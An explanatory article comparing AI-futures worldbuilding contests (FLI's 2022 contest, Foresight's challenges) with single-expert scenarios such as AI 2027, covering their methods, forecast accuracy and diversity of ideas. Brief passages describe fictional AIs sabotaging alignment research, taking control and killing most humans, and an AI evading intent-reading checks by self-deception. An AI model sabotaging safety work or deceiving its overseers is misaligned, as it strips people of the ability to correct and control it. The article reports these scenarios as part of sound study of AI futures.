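# Crowdsourced worldbuilding contests and single-expert scenarios of AI futures

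## What contest entries and expert scenarios are

People often think through a future with advanced AI by writing a concrete story about it, and worldbuilding contests and single-expert scenarios are two quite different ways of producing one. In a worldbuilding contest, an organisation offers prizes and many teams each invent a future. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, ran a large one in 2022. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, has run others through its Existential Hope programme. In a single-expert scenario, one specialist or small team describes in depth the one path they expect. The best-known example, *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, gives dates for the events in a story where AI overtakes humans at every task by the end of 2027.

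Worldbuilding means constructing a detailed, internally consistent imagined world, including its history, institutions and daily life. A contest entry is a complete world submitted by a person or team, and it has to accept some facts about the future that the organisers fix beforehand. A scenario forecast is a dated story of how events may unfold. Its writers want readers to judge it by its accuracy, whereas a worldbuilding entry set in 2045 does not fail if that year turns out differently.

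Both kinds of story use the same few terms. In FLI's contest, AGI (artificial general intelligence) meant an AI at least as good as a human at every task. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, uses a higher standard, comparing the AI with top human experts, but only on cognitive tasks. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, and a misaligned system pursues something else. Takeoff, which may be fast or slow, is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

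A story of the future can describe what is likely, what is possible or what is desirable, and much of the disagreement over these documents comes from confusing the three. A world in which alignment turns out to be easy, for example, may be possible and desirable but unlikely. FLI and Foresight asked a wide range of people for hopeful worlds, a request for what is possible and desirable. *AI 2027* tries to describe what is likely. Its foreword disclaims any recommendation and states, "Our goal is predictive accuracy." The same team wrote about what should happen in a separate document, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as the least bad plan it knew of.

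### From a blog post to a research project

Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like" on a blog in August 2021. He had meant to continue the story to AGI but admits in an introduction that he "chickened out" and stopped at 2026. He got many things wrong, but more than a year before ChatGPT he predicted chain-of-thought (models that reason in written steps before answering), heavy use of computation while models answer, sweeping US export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Introducing AI 2027*, thought that a reader who missed the date could mistake the post for a slightly garbled history of the previous four years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo about a year after the post. He left in 2024 after a public split and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

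The sequel, *AI 2027*, had several writers. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled writing the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, who supplied the overall vision. Thomas Larsen joined around the middle of that year, Romeo Dean worked part-time on computing power and security, and Alexander rewrote several drafts for readability. "Single-expert" is therefore shorthand for a single storyline controlled by one small group, however many people commented on it.

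They wrote the story in chronological order, starting with the period up to mid-2025 and continuing one period at a time until they reached an ending. Then they discarded that draft and repeated the process.

For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly assumes that computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores keep improving along their recent trends. In 2027 progress becomes faster than those trends, because by then AI systems in the story do much of the AI research. The writers track this speedup with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in a week and a half without. OpenBrain, the fictional leading company, reaches 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, and by the end of that year its AIs outperform all humans at all tasks. Although the story is told month by month, the writers thought this last stretch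 could plausibly run about five times slower or faster.

The team drew on tabletop exercises to work out how a president or chief executive might react to these developments, which no trend line covers. These exercises are wargames in which players act as governments and companies in a crisis. There were about 25 of them according to the scenario's foreword, and "more than a dozen", with hundreds of participants, according to the credits page by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues. More than 100 people also gave feedback, including dozens of specialists in AI governance and dozens in technical work.

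Five supplements accompany the story, on computing power, timelines, takeoff, the goals AIs might have, and security. Some shaped the plot more than others. Lifland told AXRP that the computing figures went into the story more or less directly, and that the team listed possible AI goals and used the most likely. But the timelines and takeoff forecasts came late, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so those two supplements mainly explain the team's reasoning. The overall timeline matched the median Kokotajlo held when the writing began. Alexander overstates the supplements' influence on the plot when he argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that they make it a contribution to a research debate and not merely a cool story.

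In the story, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's model early in 2027. Later that year, staff notice signs that the newest AI is sabotaging alignment research, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company keeps racing, and misaligned AIs come to run nearly everything and kill almost all humans with a bioweapon in 2030. In the other, the company slows down for a few months and switches to a safer design, which happens to work.

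The team wrote the race ending first and thought it more likely. Lifland said they added the slowdown ending partly to show what success might look like and partly because they worried that a single ending would make them look surer than they were. They also tried for some time to write a happy ending that did not depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that made one realistic. That failure is arguably the most informative result of the slowdown branch, and they would not have learned this without trying to write the story.

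### One path and one year

The obvious complaint is that such a detailed story hides how unsure its writers are. Each added detail lowers the odds that the whole story comes true. Lifland gave just one of its hundreds of details, the particular goals that the AIs adopt, maybe a 10% or 20% chance.

Choosing the most likely event at every step does not solve this problem. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something wild happens. A writer who chooses the most likely outcome each month will always leave the wild event out, even though at least one is more likely than not over three years (1 − 0.97³⁶, or about two in three). Lifland suspects that the team, if anything, included too few strange events.

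The year in the title caused the most trouble. 2027 was the authors' modal year, the single year they thought most likely. It was not their median, the date by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of having arrived. An invented forecaster shows how far apart these can be:

| When AGI arrives | Chance | Chance by the end of that period |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 20% | 28% |
| 2028 | 16% | 44% |
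| 2029 | 12% | 56% |
| 2030 | 8% | 64% |
| Later or never | 36% | 100% |

No year is more likely than 2027, so 2027 is the mode. The cumulative probability first passes 50% in 2029, so 2029 is the median. This forecaster can call 2027 the most likely year and still put the odds at better than two to one against AGI arriving by the end of that year. The median is later than the mode because AGI could arrive decades after 2027 but only a year or two before it.

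At publication in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026 these had moved to the end of 2030 and the start of 2035, and several newspapers reported that the authors had pushed back their date for the end of the world. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) objects that the newspapers compared an old mode with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years later, and counting from the 2027 in the title adds roughly another year. The team conceded that they had not reported their old medians very prominently. In November 2025 they had already added a note to the scenario's foreword explaining that 2027 was only the modal year.

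They still defend precision, arguing that vague statements about AI are easy to get right but hard to use, whereas a dated story gives other people something definite to dispute and lets everyone check later who was right. That is a good argument for writing the story but a weaker one for the title, since most people who have heard of *AI 2027* have not read its footnotes.

A separate criticism concerns the timelines model, which tracks the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete. The model puts roughly 40% of its probability on a curve in which each doubling of that length takes 10% less time than the one before. A computational physicist who went through the code in 2025 calculated that if the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05 and the one after that about 3.6, and the whole infinite series adds up to 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months. The curve therefore reaches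 infinity in under four years, whether AI begins with tasks of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. This result depends almost entirely on the assumed 10%, and the critic found the evidence for that figure thin.

The authors disputed much of the critique but accepted parts of it. They dropped one of their arguments for the curve and acknowledged that a graph they had shared misrepresented the model. Lifland moved his median from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because of corrections to the model. The team published a replacement model that December.

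### How the dates have held up

AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, as promised, in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026). It estimates that progress on the numerical predictions ran at about 65% of the forecast pace and that most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a predicted $18 billion. The best score by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, was 74.5%, against a predicted 85%. The top company's lead over its American rivals appeared to be zero to two months, against a predicted three to nine. The 65% depends on grouping the predictions by category; taken individually, they give a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

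*AI 2027 Tracker*, an outside scorecard from April, rates 27 of the 53 predictions it tracks as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind. The rest were still emerging or not yet testable. Hacking ability came about a year early, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown software flaws by itself, a skill the story gives to an AI of early 2027.

In the same month, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) began moving their dates earlier again in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo's median date for when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed. It also identified a clear miss. In the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", Beijing merges the country's AI research and sends most new chips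 to one giant site, but nothing like this seems to have happened.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts by superforecasters, researchers and company heads, and ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate. In the scenario, the leading company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. For the overall pace, Todd relies on the *AI 2027* team's own estimate of 70–90%, so the assessment is only partly independent.

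Then in November the scenario began to look slow on the measure that matters most to its plot, how much AI speeds up AI research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, which evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, convert this into a 1.7-fold acceleration from AI alone, which is five months ahead of the story. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows progress. By this they mean roughly that a company would choose automated researchers alone over the best human team without AI. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%.

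The turnaround is striking, but it rests heavily on one estimate about one company. No speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times would have surprised METR, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The result also counts against the team's own model. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, implied a chance below 4% of so large an acceleration by November. The parts of the story that have held up so far are mostly extrapolation, and events have not yet tested the committee's vote or either ending.

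### Several futures from one team

Collections in which experts write several contrasting futures fall between the single storyline and the open contest. Foresight's *AI Pathways* has two scenarios. In one, the world builds capable AI tools but holds back from autonomous general agents, and in the other it puts defensive and decentralised technology first. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, wrote five scenarios with alternative endings. FLI's *Tomorrow's AI* has thirteen scenarios.

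These collections can vary things that a branching story holds fixed. The two endings of *AI 2027* share everything up to the vote, so they differ in a decision and its consequences, and neither is much use to a reader who doubts that AI will improve so quickly. A collection can include one scenario in which AI improves slowly and another in which it improves quickly. Having several scenarios also makes it harder for a newspaper to mistake any one of them for the prediction.

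The writers still choose which futures to include, and different teams may not choose independently. CFG drafted its scenarios with its staff and senior fellows and took structured feedback from an outside group of experts. It also gathered informal comments from the *AI 2027* team and from Convergence Analysis, another research group with a scenario programme, and joined a study group where scenario researchers met regularly. Such contact probably catches mistakes, but it may also lead separate teams to leave out the same futures.

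## How the contests work

In an open contest, entrants choose which futures to write about, but the organiser decides what every world must have in common. FLI opened its contest on 1 January 2022 and gave teams until 15 April to design a plausible future with AGI that people would like to live in.

### What FLI hoped to get

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) announced its contest in *FLI launches Worldbuilding Contest with $100,000 in prizes*. The organisers wanted to encourage people to think more positively about the future, find ideas FLI could use in its own policy work and projects, meet possible collaborators from outside their usual network, and improve FLI's public messaging.

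Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute (FLI) and Anna Yelizarova, who managed the contest, explained the reasoning behind it in the FLI podcast episode *Anthony Aguirre and Anna Yelizarova on FLI's Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). Both thought that fiction about the future had become overwhelmingly dystopian. Aguirre argued that a society needs some picture of a good outcome before it can work toward one. Similarly, he said, a person with long-term goals for a career or a family lives differently from someone who goes through random motions each day, even if few of the goals work out as planned. He did not expect the real 2045 to match any of the entries.

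Yelizarova thought it was harder to invent a hopeful world than a dystopia, because a hopeful world requires answers to some of today's hardest problems. FLI hoped to use those answers. For example, an entrant who explained how the world had avoided an arms race might have found a policy worth investigating, as had happened after a smaller worldbuilding event FLI held in 2019. Yelizarova also wanted artists and writers to enter, as well as scientists and policy researchers, partly because people disagree so much about what a good future would be.

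The messaging goal came from a problem in risk communication. FLI worried that if it described a catastrophe too vividly, people would react to the possibility, ignore the probability, and might turn against a technology altogether. Telling people that much can be done to reduce the risk does not help enough, because it gives them no reason to accept any risk. They need some idea of the benefits, and FLI admitted that it found those benefits hard to describe for AGI.

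These goals depend on entries being believable, and for that FLI relied on a set of ground rules and a demanding entry form.

### The ground rules

Every entry had to be set in a world with the same basic conditions. The year is 2045, and AGI has existed for at least five years. Technology is advancing rapidly, and AI is transforming one sector after another. The US, the EU and China have kept a steady but uneasy balance of power, while India, Africa and South America are rising. No major war or other global catastrophe has happened. The world is not a dystopia, and its prospects look good.

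Yelizarova said that FLI picked 2045 because it is near enough for most people alive today to imagine being there. Aguirre said the organisers kept geopolitics close to the present so that entrants would concentrate on what AI changes. In a comment under the launch post, someone who helped write the rules made the same point, saying the rules were an attempt to vary one thing at a time, not a claim about what was likely.

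Several commenters objected that the world could not look so familiar five years after AGI arrived. FLI added a note to the post explaining that the rules were meant to make entrants work out how the world might avoid wars, catastrophes and upsets in the balance of power as AGI arrives. Aguirre acknowledged the tension between such a powerful technology and such a recognisable world, and considered resolving it part of the entrants' job.

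FLI gave its entrants a happy ending and asked them to explain how the world got there. *AI 2027* took nearly the opposite approach, working forward from the present to whatever ending resulted.

### Building "Core Central"

An entry had four parts. One winning example is "Core Central", written by seven University of Cambridge researchers from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022), which calls the world "Meraki", describes an AGI network run from a giant supercomputer under Antarctica. The main system, Core Central, delegates work to regional Cores and to specialised ones for fields such as health and education. These Cores act largely on their own because signals take too long to cross the planet for machines that think so quickly.

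The first part was a timeline from 2022 to 2045, with at least two events and one figure, such as a change in GDP, for every year. FLI marked down timelines that covered fewer than 23 years and disqualified those that covered fewer than ten. These rules made it hard to jump from the present to a finished utopia.

In Core Central's history, a series of scares with runaway AIs leads people to study how to control such systems, and funding for alignment research grows enormously from the late 2020s. AGI arrives around 2040. By 2043 every government has brought the Core system into its administration, and in 2045 the world is about to vote on merging into a single state. This timeline assumes that every government on Earth adopts the same AI within about three years of its invention, an assumption readers could miss in a general description without dates.

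Two of the team, John Burden and Henry Shevlin, discussed how that might happen in *Imagine*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute's podcast series about eight of the worlds. Burden described a snowball effect in which countries that use the system soon have visibly better living standards, and their neighbours join to avoid falling behind. He said he was still unsure how he felt about the gap in power this would create between members and everyone else.

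A world government would end the balance between the US, the EU and China that the ground rules require, so the team's timeline stops just before the vote. Burden thought the merger would be close to symbolic by then, because the countries' economies and administrations would already be so intertwined.

The second part was two short stories of 750 to 1,000 words each, about one person's day in 2045. Aguirre used the example of a self-driving car to explain their purpose. A writer who puts a character inside one has to decide who owns it, whether it reports on its passenger and what happens if the passenger has been drinking, while a writer who only says that such cars will exist can skip these details.

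To write its stories, the Core Central team had to decide how ordinary people would experience a system that is mostly invisible to them. The team created the Avatar, a friendly and often embodied AI that works as a teacher, doctor or therapist and passes information to and from the Cores. One of the stories also includes people who want to keep independent local AIs, even though these are less intelligent. They would vote against integration, although the timeline makes the vote look like the natural end of a trend. Burden did not think that even a very capable AI could make such separatist movements disappear.

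The third part was a set of 14 questions. FLI allowed up to 500 words for the one about who holds power in the US, the EU and China, and up to 250 for each of the others, or 3,750 in total. FLI asked how people have kept AGI safe, whether one AI system is much more powerful than the rest, and how the world avoided an arms race. It also asked for a new institution, a new technology other than AI, a sector that AI has transformed, and a major problem that AI has solved. The other questions covered inequality, life expectancy, human rights in the US and one other country, and how people find fulfilment.

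Core Central has one dominant system because the team worried that two could come into conflict. Burden argued that this could happen even if both wanted to help humanity, because their values might differ slightly. The new institution is the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, a UN agency where about 10,000 people work with parts of the AI to check that no Core drifts away from its purpose. If one does, Core Central would probably remove it. Burden pointed out that such an agency can only keep an aligned system aligned, so someone would have to align it first.

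To answer the safety question, the team proposed "intent analysis", a way to find out what an AI plans to do before it acts. In Core Central, AGI develops from an architecture modelled on the connections in the human brain, which is supposed to make its intentions readable. Burden gave the example of an imaginary copyright AI that removes unlicensed songs from people's memories. Its goal sounds harmless, but an inspector who could read its plan would stop it. He conceded that nobody yet knows how to build such a tool and that an AI might defeat it by deceiving itself. Entrants had to address safety, but they could do so by naming an invention that didn't yet exist and describing what it would do. It would have been difficult to do much more in 250 words.

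The questions about inequality and life expectancy, like the yearly figures, encouraged entrants to focus on things that can be counted. The Cambridge team built this problem into their world, where people use AI to assess new laws and argue about whether anyone can measure human goods such as fulfilment. Burden worried that a measure stops being useful once people start optimising for it. He tentatively suggested tracking so many things at once that no single measure dominates.

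The last part was an original piece of art, music, video or other non-text media, with recordings limited to five minutes. One entrant's blog post, *A year-by-year timeline to 2045* (dw2, 2022), includes the video he submitted, and another team drew a four-page comic. The requirement put off some commenters under the launch post, who were confident of their writing but said they had no talent for anything else. One planned to keep prompting an image generator until it produced something decent.

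FLI also asked that the parts fit together, for example by having characters in the stories use the institutions described in the answers. That was probably harder for a large team. Several of the Cambridge researchers had thought about entering alone before Lara Mani, who studies how to communicate catastrophic risks, brought them together. They divided up the writing and spent the later part of the project making the pieces consistent. Shevlin thought this made the world messier and more realistic, since no single story dominated it.

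Mani found the required optimism difficult. The team worked at centres that study risk, and some members had never tried to imagine AI going well. They held back for much of the process before relaxing into it, which supports Yelizarova's view that hopeful worlds are harder to write.

### From 144 entries to a winner

The contest attracted 144 teams, made up of 352 people from 44 countries, according to the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Worldbuilding competition*. The judges took about a month to choose 20 finalists, whose worlds FLI put online. The public then had a month to vote and comment, and the judges considered their feedback when ranking the finalists. FLI announced the results about two weeks after the planned date of 15 June.

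FLI did not name the judges or give a scoring scheme in the launch post, the podcast or the newsletter that announced the winners (Jones, 2022, *FLI June 2022 Newsletter*). It required each world to be plausible, aspirational and consistent with the ground rules, and asked for the four parts to cohere. It is therefore hard to tell how the judges weighed these criteria against each other, for example when comparing a very attractive world with a more believable one.

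The public had limited influence on the results. The judges had rejected 124 of the 144 entries (86%) before the month of public voting began. FLI had also planned 18 ranked prizes for the 20 finalists, so public feedback mostly affected how much each finalist won.

An entrant called Mako won first prize for a world titled "Bridging Demonstration". "Core Central" and "Crossing Points" shared second place. The "Crossing Points" team included academics from the University of Bristol, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) also featured that world in its podcast series. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Former Hackworth Fellow Envisions the Future of AI* reports that Julian Dreiman came fourth with a world of three AGIs, one each from China, Europe and the US. FLI offered ten fourth prizes, so his entry could have ranked anywhere from ninth to eighteenth.

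FLI advertised the prizes as worth more than $100,000, but the basic amounts add up to less than that:

| Prize | Number | Amount each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Second | 2 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Third | 5 | $2,000 | $10,000 |
| Fourth | 10 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Ranked prizes together | 18 | | $60,000 |
| Judges' discretionary prizes | up to 5 | up to $2,000 | up to $10,000 |
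| All prizes | up to 23 | | up to $70,000 |

The rest came from a bonus for larger teams. FLI wanted people to enter together, but a fixed prize discourages this because each new member reduces everyone else's share. FLI therefore increased the prize with team size, doubling it for a team of five. A team of five that won first prize would split $40,000, so each member would get $8,000. That is less than the $20,000 a solo winner would get, but twice what each member would have received without the bonus.

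*World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022), an IEEE Spectrum article reposted by technology24foryou, gives the maximum prize total as $140,000, which is the sum of all the prizes doubled. FLI would have paid that much only if it had awarded every discretionary prize in full and all the winners had been in teams of at least five.

The discretionary prizes let the judges reward part of an entry. Aguirre said the judges could give one to a film they loved even if the rest of the entry was not good enough to win.

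### Foresight's contests

Foresight's Existential Hope programme also ran a challenge for worlds set in 2045, and it interviewed the winners for its podcast in 2024. In the winning world, "Cities of Orare", AI-assisted prediction markets help make policy in Africa and beyond. Existential Hope describes "Rising Choir" as the runner-up. In that world, a system called V.O.I.C.E. changes how people communicate and take part in democracy. In both worlds, AI mainly helps large groups make decisions.

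Foresight then built its contests around an online course. In 2025 it offered prizes for worlds set in 2035, a decade earlier than those in FLI's contest. Existential Hope's *AI Futures Worldbuilding Course* (2026) gives the rules for the next contest, the $10,000 AI Futures Challenge 2026. Anyone aged 16 or over could enter by 30 June, alone or in a team, after finishing the free course, which takes about an hour and a half. An AI avatar guides students through the assignments, and the guest lecturers include Aguirre. The course makes it easier for people who know little about AI to enter, but it also means everyone starts from the same lessons.

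Foresight was more open than FLI about what it wanted. It published four criteria:

- imagination, or whether the world contains something new
- ambition grounded in reality, which means that a reader could trace a path to the world from the present
- coherence between technology, society, daily life and conflict
- hopefulness that does not seem naive.

The Existential Hope team reviewed the entries itself and planned to announce the winners in mid-July. The best overall world would earn $5,000. Five prizes of $1,000 would go to the best visuals, transformative technology, transformed sector and institution, and to the most inspiring vision. Foresight thus set aside half of its prize money for single strengths, whereas such prizes made up at most a seventh of the basic total in FLI's contest.

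Entrants to Foresight's challenge filled in a form with open-ended questions and uploaded media. The rules do not include FLI's yearly timeline or its assumptions about AGI and the great powers, so entrants could avoid the question that took up most of the Cambridge team's effort, how to live safely with an AGI. In "Promptopia 2035", a world in the course's online gallery, AI exists mainly as a tool.

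Foresight also allowed AI tools, provided the world was the entrant's own and not substantially someone else's work. In early 2022, one commenter's fallback for the art requirement was an image generator. By 2026, entrants could also use AI for the writing, so a polished entry is weaker evidence of effort than it was in FLI's contest.

Foresight promised to show every submission in its gallery, while FLI's public round covered only the finalists. Readers should therefore be able to see what Foresight's losing entries were like, but the gallery needs some cleaning first. It has ten pages, with eight worlds on the first, which suggests a total of 73 to 80 from the whole course, and one of them is labeled in its title as a test of the submission form.

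## Whether many entries explore more futures than one author

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) invited all kinds of people to its contest because they disagree about what a good future is, and Yelizarova said on the institute's podcast that FLI was not pushing for any particular one. This is a reason to ask many people what they want, but it leaves open whether they also think of possibilities that an expert would miss. Although 144 entries seem bound to explore more of the future than one team writing one story, FLI did not make that argument for the contest.

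A contest can explore more futures than one expert only if its authors have different blind spots and write independently, so that they don't all copy the same omission. Judges must be able to recognise the good entries, because hardly anyone will read 144 worlds. Readers must also learn from the range of entries instead of just picking a favourite.

The idea has some theoretical support. Dong and Yakura (2026), in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, cite a 2004 result by Lu Hong and Scott Page in which a diverse group of problem solvers outperforms a group of individually abler ones, even if everyone works separately. People who think about a problem differently explore different solutions, while the most able people may all get stuck on the same one. But Hong and Page's model assumes that everyone can tell which of two solutions is better,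 and nobody can do that reliably for two scenarios set in 2045.

### How shared fashions limit coverage

Coverage is the share of relevantly different futures that at least one scenario in a collection describes. In a toy model with invented numbers, an important idea, such as a treaty limiting the size of AI data centres, has a 2% chance of appearing in any given entry. If the 144 entries are independent, the chance that none of them contains it is 0.98¹⁴⁴, or about 5.5%, so the chance that at least one does is about 94.5%.

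Now suppose that the entrants all read the same books and websites. There is a 75% chance that the idea is out of fashion and no entry contains it. Otherwise, each entry has an 8% chance of containing it. The average is still 2%, so a reader of one entry is as likely to find the idea as before. But the chance that at least one entry in the contest contains it falls to about 25%.

| Entries | Chance of finding the idea if entries are independent | Chance if entrants share a fashion |
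|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 8 | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| 20 | 33.2% | 20.3% |
| 144 | 94.5% | 25.0% |
| 288 | 99.7% | 25.0% |

If all entrants share a fashion, doubling the size of the contest doesn't raise the chance of finding the idea. Recruiting from communities with different fashions works much better. If the same 144 entries came from four unrelated communities of 36, the chance would be about 66%. By this reasoning, the spread of FLI's entrants across 44 countries matters more than the number of teams, 144, provided that people in those countries weren't all reading the same things.

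The table also shows that the chance of finding the idea depends on how many entries a person reads or hears about. Someone who reads only the 20 finalists has a 33% chance even if every entry is independent, assuming the judges neither favour nor avoid the idea. Someone who only listens to the podcast series about eight of the worlds has a 15% chance.

The model is unfair to single-expert scenarios in one respect, because the team behind a scenario may consider many futures before publishing one. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes more than 30 runs of its tabletop exercise, with different results. In some runs governments let the leading company take over, in some China invades Taiwan, and a few escalate to a world war. The AI follows human intentions in some runs but not in others. But every game starts in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built a superhuman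 coder and China has stolen it, so players can't explore whether the story was right up to that point.

### One disputed assumption in every entry

The Future of Life Institute's ground rules created a similar problem, because all 144 entries had to accept them. Critics commenting on the institute's launch post doubted that the world could look so familiar five years after AGI. One expected superintelligence within a couple of years of AGI, so they thought no story could be both plausible and within the rules, and they worried that the stories would spread false assumptions. Another argued that even a slow takeoff would upset the balance of power, and that the rules described no takeoff at all.

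A defender of the rules replied that people could live with AGI for about six years before economic growth becomes explosive. On one common definition, takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over eight years before it first doubles over two. Doubling in eight years requires growth of about 9% a year, roughly twice the usual rate. If the economy reaches 9% growth halfway through that doubling, and "AGI" means the AI that exists at that point, four years of the slow doubling remain, followed by the two-year doubling. The critic answered that even 9% growth would cause serious geopolitical disruption.

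The organiser who defended the rules as a way of varying one thing at a time wrote that the contest aimed for a scenario that was interesting but not too interesting. A rapid takeoff was not guaranteed, and Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, then gave about a 20% chance that takeoff would last more than 60 months. The organiser also called the contest the first step in a larger programme of testing other assumptions, including more radical ones.

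This is a reasonable defence of the rules as an exercise, but if the 20% figure was right, then on the most natural reading of the rules all 144 teams were writing about the same fifth of possible futures. *AI 2027* falls outside that fifth, since its AIs go from superhuman coding to outperforming everyone at everything within a year. More entries written under the same rules could not have covered the other four-fifths.

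Entrants could read the rules more loosely. One critic, apparently Daniel Kokotajlo (someone replying addressed him by his username), asked whether FLI would accept a world where AGI already had mature technology but released it slowly because people had asked it to. In that world, the US, the EU and China would stay important only because people wanted them to and the AGI delegated decisions to them. A contestant replied that this was exactly the kind of work FLI was looking for. So the rules allowed some very strange worlds, although only a quite sophisticated entrant would notice this.

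FLI's later contest, described in *Superintelligence Imagined*, judged entries on how well they conveyed the risks of superintelligence. It moved away from hopeful stories, but it was a communication contest, not a second round of worldbuilding under different rules. Foresight's challenges dropped FLI's assumptions about AGI and the great powers, and may have done more to widen the range of futures explored.

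### What the finalists had in common

Within FLI's rules, the finalists differed a good deal on how many powerful AIs would exist and who could use them. "Core Central" has one dominant system, and Dreiman's world has three. In "Crossing Points", AGIs are so large, costly and heavily regulated that people mostly consult them in special settings. A team from Kenya imagined digital people who have to grow up almost as human children do. Another finalist kept AGI away from the public while narrower AI transformed everything. Neither ending of *AI 2027* has anything like these digital people or this restricted AGI.

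Some of the other ideas were much stranger. Wagner, in *Here are the finalists from FLI's $100K Worldbuilding Contest*, recommended a world where an AI designs a fungus that lives in people's bodies and improves their health and intelligence, and where humanity debates its future by building hive minds in orbit around the sun. In other finalists' worlds, digital nations replace today's countries, or governments are chosen by lottery and AI lets people talk to animals. It is hard to imagine one forecasting team producing, or wanting to produce, all of these.

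But the entries overlapped in some of the areas that matter most. Wagner was also a finalist, with a world where prediction markets help governments make wiser decisions. People in these markets bet on what will happen, and the prices serve as forecasts. According to Existential Hope, prediction markets were also the central idea of "Cities of Orare", which won Foresight's contest two years later. The two teams could easily have chosen the same institution by coincidence, but prediction markets are also popular among the sort of people who hear about these contests.

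Good ideas also spread in much the same way in Wagner's world and "Core Central". Countries that adopt the new system pull ahead, so their rivals copy them. The Kenyan and Cambridge teams both based AGI on the human brain and relied on that design to make it safer. These are answers to the hardest questions in the contest, how a reform spreads and how people keep control of AGI. If a shared answer is wrong, a second world that uses it adds little.

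In a comment under the launch post, Wagner also expressed surprise at how pessimistic many of the worlds were, given that FLI had asked for hope. Their pessimism was mostly about giant corporations and the climate. Few entrants seemed worried about alignment, and many didn't seem to realise that it was a hard problem. This is close to what the toy model predicts when entrants share a fashion, because topics that most educated people worried about in 2022 keep appearing, while those that worried mainly specialists drop out.

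Wagner is one contestant with strong opinions, and the finalists may not be typical of the 124 entries the judges rejected. Even so, the contest appears to have produced a good variety of institutions and ways of life, but less variety in the explanations of why AI turned out to be safe.

### Picking the best entry

Having many entries also makes it likely that the best one will be very good. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 144 random draws is on average about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, or in roughly the top half of one percent.

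This assumes that the judges can identify the best entry. If their scores correlate at only 0.5 with true quality, the entry they rank first has an expected quality about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, half as far as the best entry. That is only around the top tenth. A perfect judge could do as well with six or seven entries, so the contest would lose most of the benefit of attracting the other 137 or so.

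Nobody knows the real correlation for stories about 2045. An essay contest about AI run by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy gives one reason to doubt that it is high. According to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the submissions were so diverse that another panel might have selected different winners. Those judges had the fairly clear task of rewarding essays that changed their minds, whereas FLI's judges had to weigh how believable a world was against how much people would want to live there, and could not compare the entries with the real 2045.

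Research on other contests is more encouraging. Kevin Boudreau, Nicola Lacetera and Karim Lakhani (2011) analysed 9,661 software contests and found that extra competitors made everyone try less hard, because each had a smaller chance of winning, but also made it more likely that someone would find an exceptional solution. For the most uncertain problems, the gain outweighed the loss of effort. Designing a good future with AGI is certainly an uncertain problem, but software contests usually have a way to test whether an entry works, which makes an exceptional solution much easier to recognise.

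Karan Girotra, Christian Terwiesch and Karl Ulrich (2010) compared groups that brainstormed together from the start with groups whose members first worked alone. The groups whose members started alone produced more and better ideas, and were better at judging which ideas were good. Building on other people's suggestions, which is standard brainstorming advice, did not help. This supports having teams write separately. However, the groups that did better then met to discuss their ideas, and FLI's contest had no stage in which teams combined their worlds. The closest equivalent was the month of public comments.

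### Writing with AI

Entrants who use AI may all be getting suggestions from the same few models. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) recounts Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser's finding that AI-generated ideas improved individual stories but made different writers' stories more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes a study of 2,200 college admissions essays that comes closer to measuring coverage. Each additional human essay added more new ideas to the collection than each additional GPT-4 essay, and changing the prompts and settings did not eliminate the difference.

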